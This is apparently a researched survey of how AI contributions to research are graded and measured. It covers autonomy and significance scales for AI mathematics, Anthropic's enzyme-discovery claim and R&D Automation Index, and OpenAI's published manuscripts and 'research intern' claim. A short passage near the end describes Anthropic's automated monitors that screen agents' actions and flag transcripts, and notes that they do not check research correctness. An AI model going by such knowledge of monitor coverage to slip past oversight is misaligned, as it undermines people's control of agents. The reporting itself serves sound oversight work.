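| 0, negligible novelty: suitable for a student contest or exercise | none | none | Erdős problems 652, 654, 935 and 1040 |
| 1, minor novelty: new, but not enough for a research paper | none | none | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2, publication grade: publishable in a reputable journal | papers on arithmetic volumes and on decision algorithms | papers on independent sets and on a generalisation of problem 1051 | paper on eigenweights, constants that arise in arithmetic geometry |
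| 3, major advance: publishable in one of the top five general journals | none | none | none |
| 4, landmark breakthrough: of importance to a generation | none | none | none |

The solution to problem 652 is as autonomous as the eigenweights paper, but it is at the level of a student exercise. A landmark theorem would be H4 if a mathematician proved it and used AI only to find references. Rating only autonomy would make the exercise look like the greater achievement for AI. If results were rated only by significance, AI would get credit for a theorem that a person had proved.

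An open problem may not be hard. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians could grade 200 of them definitively. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 relied on unintended readings, which often made the problem trivial. Of the 13, five pointed to solutions already in the literature and four rediscovered known ones. That left four new solutions, two of them partial, from 700 attempts. Feng and colleagues concluded that many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one of them.

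The significance axis is deliberately coarse. To avoid disputes over ranking human work, Feng and colleagues made Level 2 cover most papers by professional mathematicians, from very minor to extremely influential ones. They therefore warn against taking an A2 result as a sign that AI has caught up with mathematicians. They also think only experts in the particular field can assign a significance level, and some problems have only a handful of such experts.

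Neither axis measures how much AI speeds up research. If a conversation with an AI system leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the system contributes no mathematics of its own, Feng and colleagues grade the result H even if the research might never have happened without that conversation.

Later proposals also separate autonomy from other qualities. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines six levels of autonomy, from AI as an ordinary computing tool at Level 0, through single tasks and linked workflows, to whole research programmes at Level 4 and beyond. It recommends reporting capability, generality, scale, reliability, significance and risk separately. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about an AI model for mathematics and search, grades autonomy in AI research from L1 to L5 and reserves L5 for systems that also choose their own research objectives. The eigenweights paper would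 fall short of L5 because a person asked the question.

### What a grader has to know

The prompts show how much of the idea came from a person. Feng and colleagues publish their prompts with a summary they call a human-AI interaction card. On the card for the eigenweights paper, a person asks Aletheia to compute the constants for one family of mathematical groups, then for a second and a third, and gets a correct solution each time. The person chose the questions but did not suggest a method, which supports the grade of A. The generalisation of problem 1051 has a grade of C. Its card shows that AI solved the original problem and later proposed a broad generalisation without a rigorous proof, and that people then extended the statement and proved it.

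A grader also has to know what people corrected in the AI's output. Mathematicians fixed minor inaccuracies in some of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems, and Feng and colleagues still gave those solutions an A. If someone had repaired a missing step in the main argument, a C would have been fairer. The published proof would look the same in both cases, so the grader needs to see the original output too.

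Earlier work affects the significance grade. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. GPT-5 had done a literature search that was useful to mathematicians, finding existing papers that Bloom had missed.

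AI can also repeat work from its training data without attribution and without anyone noticing, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied the four solutions it rediscovered, and found none. They acknowledge that it could still have absorbed the solutions indirectly during training.

Finally, someone independent has to check that the result is correct. A computer-checked proof in Lean removes much of the doubt, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the computer checks the proof only against the statement as encoded. It does not check that this statement matches the original question, or that the result is new.

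*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a case where people did most of these checks in public. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. The problem's wording on Bloom's site was vague, so mathematicians had to work out what Erdős had intended. They also confirmed that the AI had worked autonomously, and they looked for an earlier solution but found none.

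Such records are unusual. Companies tend to publish the result and describe how they got it, but they often keep the exact prompts, human corrections and failed attempts private. Feng and colleagues also see an incentive for AI's proponents to overstate what it can do, and for mathematicians to overstate its part in their own work to get more publicity.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats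 next to the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein.

The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, but claimed to have discovered the pattern beside the gene and what this suggested about the system.

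Anthropic said that its scientists had only given the initial instructions and run the laboratory experiments, and that the agents had decided which leads to pursue. On that account, identifying the pattern would be an A on DeepMind's autonomy axis, if the axis is extended from mathematics to biology. The whole project is closer to a C, because people did all the physical experiments. The experiment area would similarly limit the overall level on Gao and colleagues' scale.

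Outsiders cannot confirm even the first of these grades. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that the scientists did not give their precise prompts. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the prompt asked Claude to look for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. If it also suggested looking for repeats beside the genes, it would have supplied much of the idea.

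Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He said that more than a year earlier they had found the associated RNA molecules and protein, which Anthropic described as Claude's key contribution. They had not yet published. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that, according to Mestre, his group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic said its AI had located by itself.

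Mestre had also used Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on these drafts. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. NDTV found no established evidence that the company had used his work.

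Mestre's account raises separate questions about novelty and autonomy. If his group found the result first but none of its material reached Claude, then Claude rediscovered it independently, and the work would be just as autonomous but less new than Anthropic believed. If his drafts shaped Claude's answer, people supplied part of the core idea and the autonomy grade should fall. Mestre could support his claim to priority with dated drafts and data, but only Anthropic has the training records that could settle whether Claude had learned from them.

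The significance of ART is also uncertain because nobody knows what it does. Anthropic said initial experiments suggested that it might be programmable, like CRISPR. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeated DNA "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who was not involved, told CNN that the results were interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic has released the work as a preprint, which other scientists have not yet formally reviewed. Level 1 or 2 seems reasonable for now, but the grade could rise if ART leads to a working gene editor.

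Anthropic estimated that the agents' search would have taken an expert weeks or months. The agents saved a lot of time on that one step, but scientists still have to find out in the laboratory what the system does. If Mestre is right, biologists would have learned of the system anyway once his group published, so because of Claude they learned of it sooner by however long that would have taken.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

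On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The ratio of families to problems, about 9%, is not a success rate, because a family can contain several results, some manuscripts give only partial solutions, and the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI considered too minor to publish.

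OpenAI released more information than companies often do, including summaries of some of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing power used. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argued that it should also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That list would help mathematicians judge which kinds of problems the model can't solve. By contrast, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) selected its 68 problems in advance and disclosed its budget for each.

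The autonomy grade is uncertain because the prompts are missing. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the work exceeds what DeepMind's A requires and meets at least part of the condition for L5 in *ZGCM-1*. If OpenAI's staff wrote long prompts with hints about the method, some of the results might be only a C.

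Checking began at once, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the two others. It also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Retraction Watch, as cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

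Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn. That rate is low, but it is weak evidence of how many contain errors, because nobody had independently checked most of them. Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and worried most about the proofs that hadn't been checked in Lean.

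The significance grades will probably vary widely. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to a 1940s problem about operator algebras. Either could be at least a Level 3 if it is correct. Others may be closer to the easy Erdős problems. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but the group had not endorsed the findings.

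Experts have to understand a result before they can grade its significance, and some of the manuscripts are hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the collection and could not make sense of the paper. OpenAI credited the manuscripts only to itself, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), so there is no human author to ask. Feng and colleagues had people write the final versions of their papers because they believe that only a person can be accountable for the contents. Doing this for 722 manuscripts would take a great deal of time.

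## Epoch's 0-to-5 task ratings and Anthropic's index

Most research work consists of tasks like cleaning a dataset, restarting a crashed program or deciding which of two experiments to run first, which don't end in a theorem or a new enzyme. Epoch AI's scale rates how much of such tasks AI does in AI research, and Anthropic has used it to estimate how much of its own AI research Claude does.

### Why Epoch AI wanted a task list

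Epoch AI proposed its task list in June 2026 to supplement forecasts that extrapolate trends. For example, forecasters who extended trends in computing power still had to guess how much computing power AI would need to match the world's best researchers. With a full list of tasks, a forecaster could see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score does and doesn't cover.

Economists study automation by dividing jobs into tasks, usually with O\*NET, which describes about 1,000 American jobs. Its closest entry to an AI researcher is probably "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with 15 tasks. The first is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Epoch AI objects that this covers almost everything an AI engineer does, so a forecaster would learn very little from a rating of how far AI had automated it.

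Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks from earlier studies and brainstorming. It groups them into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Each phase has inputs and outputs. The "run" phase, for example, might start with a benchmark and its supporting software and end with final results. Epoch AI divides this phase into three groups of tasks: monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of processors working, and keeping the systems that serve users stable.

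Epoch AI split a task when it thought AI would plausibly automate two parts of it at very different times. It also made finer divisions where the work requires "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how well AI can do this. It considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development instead, but writing experiment code would then have appeared under every stage, and some tasks would have fitted none.

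These choices affect any total calculated from the list. If an author divides programming into ten tasks but counts choosing a research direction as one task, a simple count gives programming ten times the weight.

### The rubric applied to a training run

Epoch AI rated each task by how much its staff thought current AI systems automate it:

| Rating | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0, Not used | AI adds nothing |
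| 1, Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but the work goes on as before |
| 2, Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task in a meaningful way, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4, Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output |
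| 5, Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

One of the jobs on the list is monitoring a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Engineers watch the run, catch problems as they emerge and get it back on course. Suppose that the model's error rate suddenly starts to rise partway through. The rubric might apply as follows:

- The task earns a 2 if the engineer watches the run and uses AI for parts of the job. The AI searches the logs for the moment when the trouble began and lists possible causes. The engineer checks them, chooses a remedy and applies it.
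- It earns a 3 if the engineer hands over large pieces of work one at a time. The AI traces the problem to a corrupted batch of data and, at the engineer's request, writes a program to remove it. The engineer decides to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and restarts the run.
- It earns a 4 if the engineer simply asks the AI to keep the run healthy over the weekend. The AI notices the rising error rate, finds the bad data, removes it and prepares to restart from Saturday's saved copy. The engineer reads its report and approves the restart.

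For a task to move from 1 to 2 on the rubric, AI has to make the work noticeably faster or better, but the conditions for 3, 4 and 5 cover how much of the work AI does and how closely a person directs it, not speed. A task could therefore reach a 4 without getting any faster if the engineer spent as long checking the AI's report as she used to spend fixing the run.

### How Anthropic built its index

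Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the index with two other measurements: how well people oversee AI agents and how Anthropic divides its computing power. The stated aim is to give the public, outside organisations and governments a better view of AI development inside the leading companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype.

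Anthropic took the six ratings from Epoch AI, now under the names AL0 to AL5 (AL stands for "automation level"), but compiled its own list of tasks. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the procedure in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records of July 2026, including messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and other documents.
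2. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 are at the finest level of detail. That is an average of about 40 sampled tasks for each of the finest categories.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

Epoch AI's ratings are its staff's estimates of what current AI systems do across the field, while Anthropic's ratings describe how work gets done in one company. If Claude could lead a task but Anthropic's staff still did it by hand, the task would belong at AL0.

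As of August 2026, Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% was at AL3 or above and none at AL5. These figures imply that between 64% and 74% was at AL3 and less than 10% at AL2 or below. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "collaborates" on about 90% of the work, but that figure includes the tasks Claude leads.

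AL5 may be absent partly because Anthropic defines it strictly. Epoch AI requires "little or no human involvement" in a single task. According to Mint, an AL5 system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without any human involvement, which covers several of Epoch AI's six phases. A program that restarts crashed jobs at night without human help might meet Epoch AI's condition but not the one Mint describes.

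### Counting tasks, hours or importance

To turn thousands of ratings into one percentage, Anthropic had to decide how much each task counts. IT之家, Mint and Raj don't report how it did this. The choice can change the result a great deal, as a small invented example shows. A laboratory completes 100 research tasks in a month, and its managers divide 100 points of importance among the four kinds of work:

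| Kind of task | Number | Hours each, without AI | Total hours | Importance | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in experiment code | 60 | 1 | 60 | 10 | AL4 |
| Monitor a training run | 25 | 8 | 200 | 30 | AL3 |
| Build a dataset | 10 | 14 | 140 | 20 | AL4 |
| Choose the next large experiment | 5 | 20 | 100 | 40 | AL2 |

AI leads the bug fixes and the datasets. The laboratory could truthfully report any of these figures:

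| Weighting | Share at AL4 | Share at AL3 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Each task counts equally | 70% | 95% |
| Each hour counts equally | 40% | 80% |
| Each kind of task counts equally | 50% | 75% |
| By importance | 30% | 60% |

A count of tasks shows how often staff hand work to AI. Hours are better for estimating how much labour this saves. Importance is probably closest to what forecasters care about, but it is the hardest to measure because the managers have to judge how much each kind of work contributes to a better model.

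The weights also affect how fast the index rises. If AI also took the lead in choosing experiments, the share at AL4 would rise by 5 percentage points with tasks weighted equally, 20 with tasks weighted by hours, and 40 with tasks weighted by the importance the laboratory gives them.

Even a share measured in hours depends on which hours are counted. The example uses the time each task would take without AI. Suppose the laboratory instead counts the time its staff spend now, and AI has cut their work on a bug fix from an hour to 5 minutes and on a dataset from 14 hours to 2, while the other tasks take as long as before. The staff now spend 25 of their 325 hours on tasks that AI leads. The share at AL4 falls from 40% to about 8% because AI has saved people time on those tasks.

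### Claude as the rater

Claude both does much of the work and rates it. A separate model acts as judge, so the Claude that investigates a task doesn't also decide its level, which could catch some mistakes. But two models from the same company may share habits of judgement. If Claude tends to treat a detailed log of an agent's actions as evidence that the agent was in charge, the judge may well do the same. An agent also leaves a record of nearly everything it does, whereas the engineer's contribution might be an idea they had away from their desk and a one-line message on Slack.

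A constant bias of this kind would affect the trend less than the level. If Claude was equally generous when rating February's work, that month's figure is also too high, and it was still below 1%. So AI's part in the work has probably grown a lot, even if 26% is too high. This argument is weaker if Anthropic changed the rater or its instructions between the two dates, or if the records became more detailed as agents took on more of the work.

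Asking people to rate the work instead would have its own problems. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it concluded that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing, insufficiently detailed questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Informal polls can produce even more dramatic numbers. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, some Anthropic employees polled on Slack in October thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

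Claude can at least apply one set of instructions to 15,000 tasks, which would take people a very long time. Anthropic could combine the two methods by asking staff to rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers. If the true share is near 26%, a sample of 400 tasks would have a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. The staff might still misjudge their own part, but outsiders would learn how often the staff disagreed with Claude and in which direction.

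### Work without a record

Anthropic can rate only work that appears in its records. A researcher may decide to abandon a project while talking to a colleague over lunch, and the records may contain only the cancelled job. Much of the missing work is likely to be human, because people think and talk without writing everything down, so leaving it out would make AI's share look too large. If the records covered 80% of all the work and AI led none of the rest, the true share at AL4 would be 0.8 × 26%, or about 21%.

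The error could also go the other way, understating Claude's contribution. A researcher who talks through an experimental design with Claude and then posts the finished plan on Slack may appear to have written it alone. Anthropic could reduce this problem by matching its work records with its logs of conversations with Claude, but it would still have no record of what people said to each other in person.

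### When the tasks change

AI also changes which tasks a company does. In the invented laboratory, bug fixes now take so little effort that the staff ask for 240 a month instead of 60. If each task counts equally, the share at AL4 rises from 70% to 250/280, or about 89%, although AI has not taken the lead in any new kind of work. The extra bug fixes may be useful, but the staff probably didn't consider them worth an hour of their own time.

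A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar objection to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs", calling that measure relatively useless because it ignores how having AI changes the work a company does.

This is already happening at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Managers have doubled the number of code changes they make. These figures cover the whole company, not only AI research, but they suggest that a list of tasks can go out of date within a year.

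Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem when people change what they buy. If they keep the same basket of goods, they can compare one month with another, but the basket becomes less typical over time. If they update it, part of any measured change comes from the new contents. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) notes that Anthropic's chart of the index goes back to August 2025, whereas the sampled tasks come from July 2026. If Anthropic applied the July list to earlier months, the early figures leave out any tasks that AI had made unnecessary by July and include tasks that hardly existed at the time.

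Supervision is especially hard to count. Suppose an engineer spends her day directing ten agents, each leading a programming task. An index that leaves out her directing might count ten tasks, all at AL4, for a share of 100%. If it includes the directing as an eleventh task, done by a person, the share falls to 91%. If it weights tasks by the hours people now spend on them, her directing might be nearly all of the work, and the share at AL4 would be close to zero.

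### The line between AL3 and AL4

At AL3 a person directs the AI closely, and at AL4 a person gives it a high-level request and then supervises. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose an engineer gives Claude the high-level request to make a training program run faster. Over the next two hours she rejects its first plan, tells it to leave one file alone and asks for another test. She can correct its course at AL4, but enough corrections would amount to the close direction of AL3, and Epoch AI doesn't specify how many.

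*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This division of labour resembles AL4 if the person decided only on the goal at the start, but is closer to AL3 if the person kept deciding on the next step.

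The study also found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. The same model could therefore be at AL4 for an expert and AL3 for a newcomer on the same task. A company could raise its share at AL4 by training its staff or giving the work to more experienced people.

The line between AL3 and AL4 has a large effect on the index because at least 64% of the measured work is at AL3. Even if nobody at Anthropic worked differently, the headline share would rise from 26% to at least 32% if the judge moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4. It would fall to about 20% if the judge moved a quarter of the AL4 tasks down.

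This may also explain part of the jump since February. Suppose Claude needed five corrections on a typical task in February and three by August, and the judge sets the threshold between AL3 and AL4 at four. A large share of the work would move from AL3 to AL4, even though Claude improved only modestly on each task. Making fewer corrections would still help the engineers, but the index would have risen sharply because so many tasks were near the threshold.

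Other evidence suggests that people remain closely involved. According to Diario Popular, METR's autumn 2026 review of Anthropic found that researchers used the company's models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. Business Today reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Both findings are compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work, because AL4 requires a person to supervise and approve. Waiting time is also hard to interpret, since an agent that needs only one approval may wait for hours if the engineer is busy.

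The line between AL4 and AL5 can also be unclear. If an engineer approves fifty results without reading them, the tasks remain at AL4 because the records show human approval, even though AI has in practice done them alone. Anthropic's finding that nothing is at AL5 therefore depends partly on how carefully its staff check what they approve.

### Anthropic's safeguards and outside checks

Anthropic's other two measurements concern the safety of this work. Raj reports that around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than 1 billion agent decisions from August, or at least 21,000. A second system examines what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further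 review. About 50 of those go to people.

These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, including patterns that develop gradually across several agents. They don't check whether the research is correct, so they can't replace the supervision that AL4 assumes, and they don't verify the ratings in the index. Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of what it used for AI-driven research. It cautioned that these shares are an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research often needs less computing power than training a leading model.

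Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to provide independent checks. It says they will have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor important measurements, including those in the September post. Campbell adds that, according to Anthropic, other AI companies could reproduce its measurements and third parties could validate the results.

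Anthropic's main argument is that the public needs more information about how quickly AI is taking over AI research, and most of that information is inside the companies. Another good reason for outside checks is that Anthropic has something to gain from the number. The company is preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and a high figure might impress investors. A high figure also supports chief executive Dario Amodei's case for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. But a figure that seemed too high could alarm regulators, so it isn't clear whether these interests favor a higher or lower figure.

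METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how much outsiders might learn. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research, not how many tasks AI leads. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

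Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He also said that reviewers with more access can understand more, and that the review showed why outside evaluators are a good idea.

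His reason for secrecy seems weaker for the index. Evaluators could publish the weights, the share at each level within each of Epoch AI's six phases, and how often human raters agreed with Claude, without describing any training methods. The breakdown by phase would be especially useful because it would show whether the 26% reflects Claude leading mostly programming tasks or also many of the decisions about what to research.

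Coverage in mid-October still gave the September figures, as in EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). On 5 November McCandlish said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its AI progress.

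## OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

Anthropic's index grades work the company has already done, whereas OpenAI named two levels in advance and set a target date for each: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first level, and it published further evidence on 18 November.

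### What OpenAI announced in October 2025

Altman and Pachocki presented the goals in a livestream at the end of October 2025. Altman called the intern goal "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a post the next day, which Kellogg reproduced in *automated research* (2025), Altman wrote that the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the processors that train and run AI models. He wrote that OpenAI hoped to have a "true automated AI researcher" eighteen months after the intern, but that it might "totally fail".

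Altman's post did not define either level, but Pachocki said a little more about them in the livestream. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, an unsigned account of the event, the intern would use a great deal of computation to speed up researchers' work significantly. Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes a description of the second level as a system capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects".

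When someone asked Altman when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and gave the second goal, set for March 2028, instead, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

The following month, OpenAI separately forecast modest AI-driven discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones by 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*. These dates nearly match those of the research goals, but an AI research intern could complete all its assigned work without discovering anything.

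### The definition of September 2026

When OpenAI declared the first goal met, it defined the goal as performing well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a few days. Unlike OpenAI's October 2025 description, this definition has no condition on the number of processors and doesn't require the system to speed anyone up. A rating of 4 on Epoch AI's scale doesn't require a speedup either.

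The new wording does fit what Pachocki said earlier in 2026 in an interview, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He distinguishes an intern from a full researcher by how long the system works mostly on its own and how specific its instructions must be. OpenAI had therefore probably settled on a definition based on tasks before it announced success. But Altman's October post gave outsiders no such definition, so they could not have agreed in advance on what would count as a failure.

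### Agent hours, spending and experiments

Most of the evidence OpenAI published in September concerns how much its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. OpenAI defines an agent-workday as eight hours of running time. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than people's total working time.

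The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much research they produce. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full agent-workday, far more than one that solves the problem in ten minutes. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, therefore misdescribes the figure as agents producing more than three days of research output for each day that people work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the scientific output.

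Spending has the same limitation. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for the typical research employee had grown 124-fold since December. The multiple is so large partly because the median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

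Experiment counts are a more direct measure of research. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become more widespread, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from agents.

An experiment count also gives a test on an old model the same weight as a test on the newest one. This mattered in August, when OpenAI tightened security around its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to one type of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, so OpenAI's staff could stay just as busy while doing less work on Astra.

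OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are more useful for judging an intern. In reply to a reader's question, OpenAI explained that it took a random 2% of conversations between staff and agents from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded cases with an unclear outcome and grouped tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose over the period, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

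### Success without help

The November report separates out the tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are averages, and success rates varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

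The company cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that this could explain part of the improvement. For example, if agents always succeeded at 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, their overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% when the share of easy tasks rose from 6% to 52%, even though the agents had not improved.

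Only a very large shift could produce the whole gain in this way, so better agents probably account for some of it. The bias could also run in the other direction. In September OpenAI observed that staff were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If the tasks became harder even within the two-to-four-hour group, the agents improved by more than the figures show. OpenAI could settle this by giving successive models the same set of past tasks.

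Use of agents continued to grow quickly. The median researcher's daily spending rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Infobae reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. This isn't directly comparable with August's figure of 3.1, which was per workday of human labour. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per workday.

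By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at their busiest, and over 10% were running at least 16, according to a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Running many agents makes a low success rate less of a problem, because a researcher can give several agents the same problem and keep the best answer, provided that checking the answers takes less time than doing the work. But TechRadar reports that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

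### Whether OpenAI has reached the first level

The definition includes tasks of "a few days", but OpenAI has published success rates only for tasks of up to eight hours, or one working day. The longer tasks are the most demanding part of its claim.

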